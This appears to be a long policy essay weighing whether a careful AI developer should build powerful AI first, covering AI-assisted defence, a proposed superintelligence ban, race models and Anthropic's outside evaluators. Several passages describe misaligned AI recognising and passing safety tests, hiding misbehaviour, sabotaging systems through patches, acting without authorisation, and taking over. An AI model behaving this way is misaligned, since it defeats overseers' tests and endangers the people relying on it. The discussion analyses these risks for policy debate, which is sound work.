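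If owners patch half of the remaining systems every three months, lengthening the gap from four months to seven raises the share of patched systems from 60% to 80%. Keeping the four-month gap but patching half of the remaining systems every 60 days raises it only to 75%. Slowing the spread of dangerous models could therefore help defenders at least as much as faster patching, so a developer that wants this plan to work has a reason to support the slowdown Amodei now asks for.

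Defenders also face a harder task than fixing a single flaw, because frontier models keep finding more. If the models first find a flaw in month six, defenders have only a month to fix it. In a memo quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warns that attackers gain "disproportionate benefit" from AI because existing patching routines were not built for so many discoveries.

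Anthropic expects this to be a temporary problem. Once software developers can scan all new code with an AI model before releasing it, an attacker with the same model should find much less to exploit. That is plausible for new software, but old software will stay in use for decades. A stronger model may also find flaws that the previous one missed. Defenders would then need early access to every new generation of models, from whichever AI developer was ahead.

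OpenAI has suggested going further by permanently scanning the whole internet and either warning the owners of vulnerable systems or patching the systems directly. This could reach owners who never update. But patching would mean letting somebody change other people's computers, and the original plan was attractive partly because it did not need that authority.

### Engineered pathogens

To defend against an engineered disease, an AI would have to recognise an unfamiliar pathogen in genetic data from patients or sewage, then help scientists design tests, drugs and vaccines. It could also help companies that make DNA spot dangerous orders. People would still have to collect the samples, test the drugs for safety, and manufacture and deliver them. Health agencies, DNA manufacturers, drug companies, regulators and hospitals must cooperate, and the public must be willing to take a new vaccine.

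The COVID-19 pandemic shows that design is a small part of this work. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than a week of those eleven months. AI might also shorten the later stages, for example by choosing better vaccine candidates for trials, but the trials would still need volunteers and time.

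Attackers may therefore keep an advantage in biology even if defenders have better AI. A pathogen copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Defenders also have to prepare for many diseases, any of which an attacker could choose. They have no biological defence that can be distributed like a software patch, which can reach a million computers overnight. The UK estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months covers only cyber tasks, but a similar lag in biology would be shorter than the time the COVID-19 vaccine took.

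Good masks, ventilation and ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air protect against almost any airborne disease. People can put these defences in place before an attack, without knowing which pathogen to expect. Buterin favours this kind of defence, and it may be the best response to the attacker's advantage. That gives governments a good reason to improve ventilation. But these defences mostly need money, factories and willing building owners, so they give AI developers only a weak reason to build stronger models.

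### Checking agreements, forecasting and negotiation

AI could help rivals check that each is keeping a promise to limit AI development. It would have to compare power records, satellite images and logs from AI chips to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, ideally without revealing either side's secrets. This would also require counting the chips, fitting them with meters that are hard to tamper with, and letting inspectors into data centres. Chip makers, data-centre owners and the rival governments would all have to agree to these measures.

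Each side would also have to trust the AI that does the checking, and would have good reason to distrust one the other had trained. They might do better with a simple system that both could examine, even if it were less capable. Unlike software repair, verification cannot start without the rivals' consent. But a believable offer of verification could make them more willing to agree, since each would have less to fear from secret cheating.

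Forethought proposes AI assistants that help leaders understand fast-moving situations and so avoid catastrophic decisions. These assistants must forecast accurately and estimate their own uncertainty reliably. Researchers can score them on ordinary questions once the answers are known, but they have few past catastrophes to test them on. Good forecasts are also useful only if leaders ask for them and listen when the answers are unwelcome.

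The same paper suggests that automated negotiation could help AI laboratories and countries reach agreements. An AI could search far more possible deals than human diplomats have time to discuss. Both sides would have to tell it honestly what they want, or at least what they would accept, and somebody with authority would have to commit them to the result. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if it supplied the adviser for talks about whether AI companies should slow down.

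These uses could strengthen the case for building first more than their modest technical demands suggest. A successful negotiation could create more time, whereas fixing software uses up the time that a lead provides. Existing models may be strong enough to help, in which case a developer could begin without building anything more dangerous.

### What defences can do about a misaligned superintelligence

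Patches and vaccines protect against attacks that defenders can anticipate. A misaligned superintelligence might find flaws that no weaker model could recognise, persuade employees to give it access, or gain power through businesses and politics without breaking into anything. Nobody has shown that secure software and good ventilation could stop such a system.

The plan is also dangerous if the defenders' own AI is misaligned. Frontier models would have access to the code behind banks, hospitals and power stations, and people would install what the models write, so a misaligned model would be very well placed to sabotage those systems. AI agents have already taken harmful actions that nobody authorised, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so defenders need to check the patches as carefully as the flaws.

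Supporters reply that the defences only have to protect people from criminals and early misaligned systems until governments reach agreements and researchers find better ways to align AI. This is a more reasonable standard than permanent protection, and it fits Karnofsky's list, in which defensive deployment is one of several measures. Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments also prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two if milder measures fail.

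Better defences would raise the level of capability at which an unaligned AI becomes fatal, as Christiano hopes. That could give people valuable extra months or years if AI improves gradually, but if it improves very suddenly, as Soares expects, it could pass the old and new levels at almost the same time.

The reply also relies on people using the extra time well. When defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, there are no victims and few headlines, unlike after the Hugging Face attack. If defence succeeds, governments may therefore see less need for the agreements they were supposed to use that time to reach.

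## The case against building first

In every version of the plan, a careful developer builds a very powerful AI. Some opponents think nobody can control such a system with existing methods, so it makes little difference who builds it. Others say that private companies have no right to take this risk for everyone, even if they might succeed. Still others argue that the money, talent and influence now used for building would do more good if used for an enforced halt, or for slower development under joint control. People can accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

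### Why care might make no difference

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the technical objection that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, even if the most careful developer built it.

Like Pachocki, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI more than they design it. Nobody writes the system's goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left people with a taste for sweetness. Once people had laboratories, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody who had only watched Stone Age people eat could have predicted that. An AI might likewise behave well until it was clever enough to create new options for itself, and then pursue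 something nobody wanted. Whatever its goal, the AI could probably use the planet's energy and materials to pursue it further, and people would be in the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment research to alchemy. If they are right, a careful developer is no more likely than a careless one to succeed in aligning a powerful AI, even if it tests more, trains more slowly and holds back a system that looks wrong.

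Some critics of building first think the hardest part of making AI safe is the transition from an AI too weak to kill everyone to one that could win a conflict with humanity. Engineers can find and correct faults before that transition, but a serious fault afterward leaves nobody to correct it. Engineers have a similar problem with space probes, which they can test on the ground but cannot fetch back for repair. Developers can test an AI only while it has no chance of winning, but they need to know how it will behave once it has one.

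Some invented figures show why earlier success may be weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks its new system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned system would pass the safety tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the system is aligned to 91%. If a misaligned system can recognise the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. More tests of the same kind would add little, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

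People who expect gradual progress doubt that the line between before and after is so sharp, and think lessons from one system should mostly apply to a slightly stronger one. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports their view, as it did Altman's case for gradual release. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system that successfully hid its misbehaviour would not appear in the record, and that finding misbehaviour in weak systems falls far short of knowing how to remove its cause.

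Their argument gives a strong reason to distrust good behaviour as proof of safety, but it does not establish how likely a superintelligence is to be hostile. The near-certainty in the title also depends on the claim that hardly any of the goals training might produce would leave humans alive. Nobody has measured how many would. If the true chance of disaster were 30%, a careful developer might be able to lower it, and it would matter which developer built the system.

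### Whether companies have the right to take the risk

The political objection would still apply if a careful developer cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The people exposed to the remaining 15% never agreed to it, and most will never own shares in the company. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that improves the patient's chances.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published five days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting an industry design its own supervision. Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them when they got in its way. His main example is the embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government forces banks to admit them.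 He expects that evaluators at Anthropic would study the same models as its staff, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, and would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

Amodei answers part of this in his November essay, where he says he now wants a law that requires evaluators and lets the government block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic will fight for such a law. According to Common Dreams, he says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

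About two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). This is some evidence that the public has not accepted the risk, though people can fear a technology and still want their country to have it.

Developers can reply that if others will build powerful AI anyway, staying out would not give the public a choice about facing the danger. This is true if condition 1 holds, but that is a reason to ask voters for permission and doesn't excuse going ahead without it. Even a law authorising the work would give only the consent of the country that passed it, and a catastrophe would also kill people in other countries.

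### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar want Congress to refuse that permission. Sanders introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence.

It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not already been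 released. Without an exemption for research, the pause would stop safety researchers from altering today's advanced models to learn how to make them safer.

After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' statement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also commits the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

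Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say existing models already do. In the version they introduced, the system must exceed humans across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. The second test covers a system that is dangerous without being good at everything, but somebody would have to judge whether a system had that ability without testing it directly.

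Both bills went to committee and are still there. When the sponsors introduced them, the Associated Press said they were unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It also named supporters inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that he would reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January (*Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, Common Dreams, 2026). Democrats will control the Senate by then (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026), but not all of them support a ban, and President Trump, who has resisted stronger oversight, could veto one.

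### MIRI's comparison of four paths

MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication after mid-2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, companies build with little government interference. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide, much as in the entente strategy. "Threat of Sabotage" is the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. The team prefers "Off Switch and Halt", and rates each path on four dangers:

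| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship. The ratings are the team's judgements, and the low ratings for a halt apply only if countries establish and maintain it. A halt that broke down after five years could turn into any of the other three paths.

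An Off Switch is the legal and technical infrastructure for stopping AI development worldwide. A Halt is the decision to use it. Development would then stay stopped until researchers had "justified confidence" that it could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. The team separates the two because people who doubt that AI will escape control might still want governments to be able to stop AI development in an emergency, for instance if terrorists were using AI to make weapons.

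A halt would need the same chip counts and inspections as any other verified limit on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to keep more than eight of 2024's best chips without international monitoring, and they accept that countries might have to destroy a data centre whose owner refused to be monitored.

Limits on chips also weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same system with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten a decade from now. A long halt would therefore need ever stricter chip limits or a ban on some research, though researchers can share ideas without moving any hardware. The same team's draft agreement, published in November 2025, includes both kinds of restriction.

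### Plan A and the slower path

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI, wants to delay superintelligence without stopping AI development. In 2026 it published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries make all their AI research public, so that each can check on the other and nobody gains much by racing ahead. The group hopes to avoid the default, "Plan D", which is to race at full speed.

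The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare in August that the scenario assumes the government will do what its authors recommend. They wrote it out year by year to see whether the plan still made sense in detail. He may now regret that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to get and would make such a deal more likely.

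AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the same month, offers four tentative forms that domestic regulation could take:

- **A pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.
- **Quotas.** At least 70% of computing power would go to customers and 25% to safety research, with the code and results made public. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.
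- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help develop new ones.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum.

The group would start with the pause, choose between the quotas and the rule on older models, and eventually move to the limit on risk, which it considers the best option if governments could run it competently.

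In its example of such a limit, assessors think that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to 40% while staying ahead of China. The permitted risk would be roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies running that risk would together reach about 40% in a year and a half. For comparison, the group points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. People who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would reject the 1% limit for the same reason they reject Anthropic's strategy.

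The group expects that if the United States halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. Domestic rules could therefore gain at most about a year of time, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

### AI that explains without acting

Some researchers hope to get the benefits of AI without building the systems that worry MIRI most. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. The system could help scientists with research, and it could act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause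 harm and blocking the dangerous ones. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

A Scientist AI would weaken the claim that only frontier agents can deliver new medicines or safety tools. But a guardrail has to understand what an agent is planning, so it may need to be nearly as capable as the agent. Somebody could also turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. The Sanders and Casar bill bases its threshold on computation, regardless of whether a system acts, so it would pause a large Scientist AI along with other large systems.

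### The builders' replies

Amodei gives four reasons against stopping AI development: stopping is infeasible, authoritarian states would get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and AI can be built safely.

The claim that a halt is infeasible is a prediction about governments, and the heads of AI companies help make it true when they tell legislators so. If every country joined a halt, the prediction would be mostly wrong, although some countries might join and cheat. Amodei's own proposal to govern the pace of AI development would, if extended worldwide, need much the same inspectors and chip records as a halt. A halt would be harder to maintain, because countries would give up more and so be more tempted to cheat.

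The worry about authoritarian states would disappear if they joined a halt in AI development and kept their word. Until then, it is a serious reason not to stop alone for long. The AI Futures Project accepts this and would let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

If every country joined a halt, the benefits of AI would be just as large, and so would the loss from delaying them. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that powerful AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a halt delayed it by ten years. About 60 million people would then die whom AI could have saved. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. On these figures, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.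 The benefits are therefore a good reason to refuse a halt only for someone who thinks the risk is very small or that a halt would hardly reduce it.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and that could be true whatever other countries did. But if those countries had all agreed to wait, nobody would need to be first, and he would have time to prove his claim before building.

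### What the opponents' plan assumes

Opponents often call the developers' plans vague, but their own plans also have large gaps. MIRI's team lists about 400 open research questions, including what features an effective Off Switch needs and which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt. A halt is easiest to verify while frontier training takes many thousands of chips in huge data centres. The AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement. It wants governments to develop hardware that can check how a data centre uses its chips. If countries had to act before this hardware was ready, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while.

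A slowdown agreement would also be hard to enforce, because American prison sentences do not deter foreign governments and using force risks war. The agreement might also add to the danger if countries kept making chips that they could not use for training, because they could put all that computing power into AI at once if it collapsed. *Plan A* therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. Neither side would gain from breaking the agreement as long as both believed the threat.

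Political will is growing, but voters and legislators have not yet faced the sacrifices involved. Voting against a data centre down the road is easier than giving up a new cancer drug for ten years because of a danger that experts dispute. MIRI's plan requires governments to maintain such sacrifices through several elections, and probably through changes of leadership in China.

The opponents also have not settled who would decide that it was safe to continue. MIRI's "justified confidence" could mean a mathematical proof to one scientist and ten years without an accident to another. The AI Futures Project wanted outside assessors to estimate each company's risk, but in November two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They warned that approving models case by case could let companies "continue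 dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

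## Whether a careful developer lowers the risk or speeds up the race

A careful company's rivals will keep developing AI whether or not it joins them, and joining adds another competitor. The case for building first holds only if those rivals would build powerful AI soon either way (condition 1) and the newcomer does more good than harm (condition 2). Researchers have studied newcomers with mathematical models of races, and since 2021 they have also been able to observe a real one, Anthropic.

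### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk because those teams never finish their AI.

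A team that drops a precaution is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. How many precautions it drops depends partly on how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, and partly on "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

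In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *μ* is the highest capability a team can have, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. Below the cap, doubling the number of teams halves each team's safety level.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with an enmity of 1, in which skill can be worth up to twice as much as dropping every precaution (*μ* = 2).

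| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here, extra teams raise the risk except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. If enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

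Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk in the table because a team that finds a competitor close behind has a reason to cut corners. That result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a small lead makes a team more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Competitors who learn that they are far apart cut fewer corners, and this usually outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close. Knowing each other's capabilities is then safer than knowing only one's own, unless a small lead almost guarantees a win.

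In the 2013 model, each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. If the firms can hide their newest systems for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because one could gain a large lead before the other noticed. This model is closer to the situation of real developers, who watch each other for years, and its result gives them a reason to be open about what their internal models can do.

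In the 2013 model, all the teams have the same level of enmity toward each other and reason in the same way. The model therefore shows the danger of adding another ordinary competitor, but Anthropic claims to be an unusually careful one.

### Whether one failure is enough

Considering only how safe the winner is makes sense if the first powerful AI determines the outcome, for instance because its owner uses it to stop the other developers. But if several developers finish within months of each other, any of them could cause a catastrophe. Some invented figures show how much this difference matters.

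Suppose two developers are racing, and each one's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A third developer, whose AI would have a 10% chance, is deciding whether to join the race.

**Only the winner matters.** With two developers, the risk is 20% whoever wins. If a third developer with a 10% risk joins and all three are equally likely to win, the risk falls to the average of the three, 16.7%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each developer's risk by a fifth, to 24%, 24% and 12%, the average is 20%, the same as with two developers.

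**If any one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe**, adding a third developer raises the risk, even if it is more likely to succeed than the other two. Suppose the first two each have an 80% chance of success, the third has a 90% chance, and failures are independent. The first two both succeed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the risk is 36%. With the third, all succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6% of the time, and the risk rises to 42.4%.

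| Situation | Risk if only the winner matters | Risk if any one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers at 20% | 20% | 36% |
| A third joins at 10% | 16.7% | 42.4% |
| A third joins, and everyone's risk rises by a fifth | 20% | 49.2% |
| A third joins at 10%, and the other two fall to 15% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

When any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the newcomer can't lower the total risk just by being safe itself. Even if its AI were certain to be safe, the risk would stay at 36%. To lower the total, it has to make its rivals safer or protect people from their failures. In this example, it would have to bring each rival's risk below about 15.7% just to offset the risk it adds. If its AI instead stopped half of its rivals' failures from becoming catastrophes, the total would fall to about 27%.

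Developers' failures may not be independent, since they use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all three developers would fail in exactly the same circumstances, a newcomer would add little danger, but its separate attempt at safety would also be worth little.

So the case for taking part depends on which of these pictures is right. Amodei's account of the industry fits the second better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter about the AI business, reports him saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has no declared plan to stop its rivals by force if it finishes first. However safe its own models are, its case therefore depends on its influence over other developers and on the defences its models make possible.

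### How rivals might respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory gains the full commercial benefit of going faster but counts only its own share of the danger. Gan takes his main inputs, including a 75% risk at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so his results describe a scenario, not forecasts. At the start, three laboratories each put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety.

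| What the three laboratories do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One almost stops capability research, and the others respond as they please | 57% |
| All raise safety to 25% of their computing power, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| All follow a common limit on capability research | 6% |

The second row is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example, because the two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. On Gan's figures, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if they hadn't slowed, because the restrained laboratory was no longer adding much danger of its own. Its influence on the rivals lowered the risk by about four more percentage points.

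The third row shows roughly what would happen if the race to the top succeeded completely and every laboratory gave safety five times as much computing power. The risk falls by 21 points, a worthwhile reduction. But the laboratories also respond by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research.

Newcomers also raise the risk in Gan's model, from 53% with two racing laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. He assumes that the number of laboratories does not change the total danger at any given pace, so the whole increase comes from laboratories moving faster. All these differences shrink if the race is less dangerous to begin with.

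Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree that more firms make a race riskier, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. But in their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. Making that commitment convincing will be harder for a private company that needs customers than for a government.

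A careful developer may have a worse effect by taking the lead than by staying just behind the leader, because rivals that fall behind may take more risks. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in a short game have much less to lose than a company does, but the result is still a problem for a developer that wants to lead so that it can set an example. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

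In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms sometimes slow down purely out of self-interest. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, but it stops being stable when the risk is high, because each firm would lose its future profits in a disaster. If real developers behave this way, a company could slow its rivals more by producing convincing evidence of danger than by merely behaving well. This supports Anthropic's original reason for studying frontier models, provided that its rivals believe its findings.

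### What rivals have copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a framework based on a similar idea that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies, including Meta and Musk's xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. A California law now requires large developers to publish one.

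This sequence, from one company's practice to an industry habit to a legal duty, is what Amodei's idea of a race to the top predicts. But the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example. A framework is also easy to copy, because the company that writes it usually decides what counts as dangerous and can change its mind later, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

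The embedded evaluators are a more demanding test, because a company that admits them gives up some of its privacy. Amodei proposed them in an essay published on 12 September 2026. Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

The promise proved harder to carry out than to make. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models:

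- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what it covers.

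These terms are much better than a company's usual arrangements with outside testers, but only METR has them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. In a tier between these two, evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does. Anthropic chooses the evaluators at every level.

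Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice behind them, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people can still find serious problems, but if they report none in some part of the company, that would be only weak evidence that none exist there.

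In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's part as a promise. So Amodei's example quickly led his main rival to make a promise, but whether outsiders can see more at OpenAI will depend on the terms it agrees to.

The evaluators could help slow the race by making capabilities harder to hide, but they have no power over its speed. Gan points out that the White House Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI either, and that it has no penalties. The practices that have spread most readily let companies continue at their own pace.

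### Whether Anthropic sped up the field

Anthropic gave up an early chance to lead the market when it kept the first version of Claude private in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial race anyway. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to put caution ahead of commercial advantage, but also that one company can gain little time by holding back.

By April 2026 Anthropic was at the front of the field. It kept Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, from the public too, but everyone in the industry now knew what was possible. Eleven weeks later OpenAI announced Daybreak. The announcement can count as evidence of a race to the top, because OpenAI gave more defenders access, and of a capability race, because a rival needs an equally strong model to offer the same service.

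In 2023, people who worry about AI risk were already arguing over Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Some critics guessed that its existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. They thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. They also thought each new feature from Anthropic, such as Claude's ability to read very long documents, would force OpenAI to respond with something impressive. They expected the effect to grow, because successful products attract money and staff to the whole field.

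Defenders of the company replied that releasing a product a few months early does not bring powerful AI closer by the same amount. Researchers would have kept making models larger anyway, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much if ChatGPT had not come first. If ChatGPT had come later, governments would also have taken notice later. And once ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, one more careful company could do little to speed things up. This last point is persuasive for 2023 but weaker for a company in the lead, because its competitors learn from its new models what to aim for.

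We can't know how those years would have gone without Anthropic, so any figure for how much it sped up AI development is a guess. But if Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, then speeding up development by a few months did little harm in 2023 and would do much more now that Anthropic is among the leaders.

Gan's model gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's practice of not publishing its capability research. In his model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. He adds that real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. A company that published while the others kept their secrets would face the drawbacks of this policy without getting its main benefit.

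### Whether others would have built it anyway

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, other companies would probably match its models within months. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Condition 1 is therefore well supported for any single company in 2026. It was less certain for the first builders, who had fewer competitors and whose success helped attract more.

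In the model that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use, once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so, as Dziuda told UChicago News, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Each firm could truthfully say that the others would continue without it, even though every firm would be better off if they all stopped.

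Governments reason in the same way about each other. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think like this might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. Condition 1 is a good argument against asking one company to stop alone, but it doesn't apply to a proposal that everyone stop or slow down together, because under such an agreement the others would not be building.

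### Customers and shareholders

Anthropic has answered to stock-market investors since November 2026. It sold its shares at $83, and the price briefly fell below that within weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That morning the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh.

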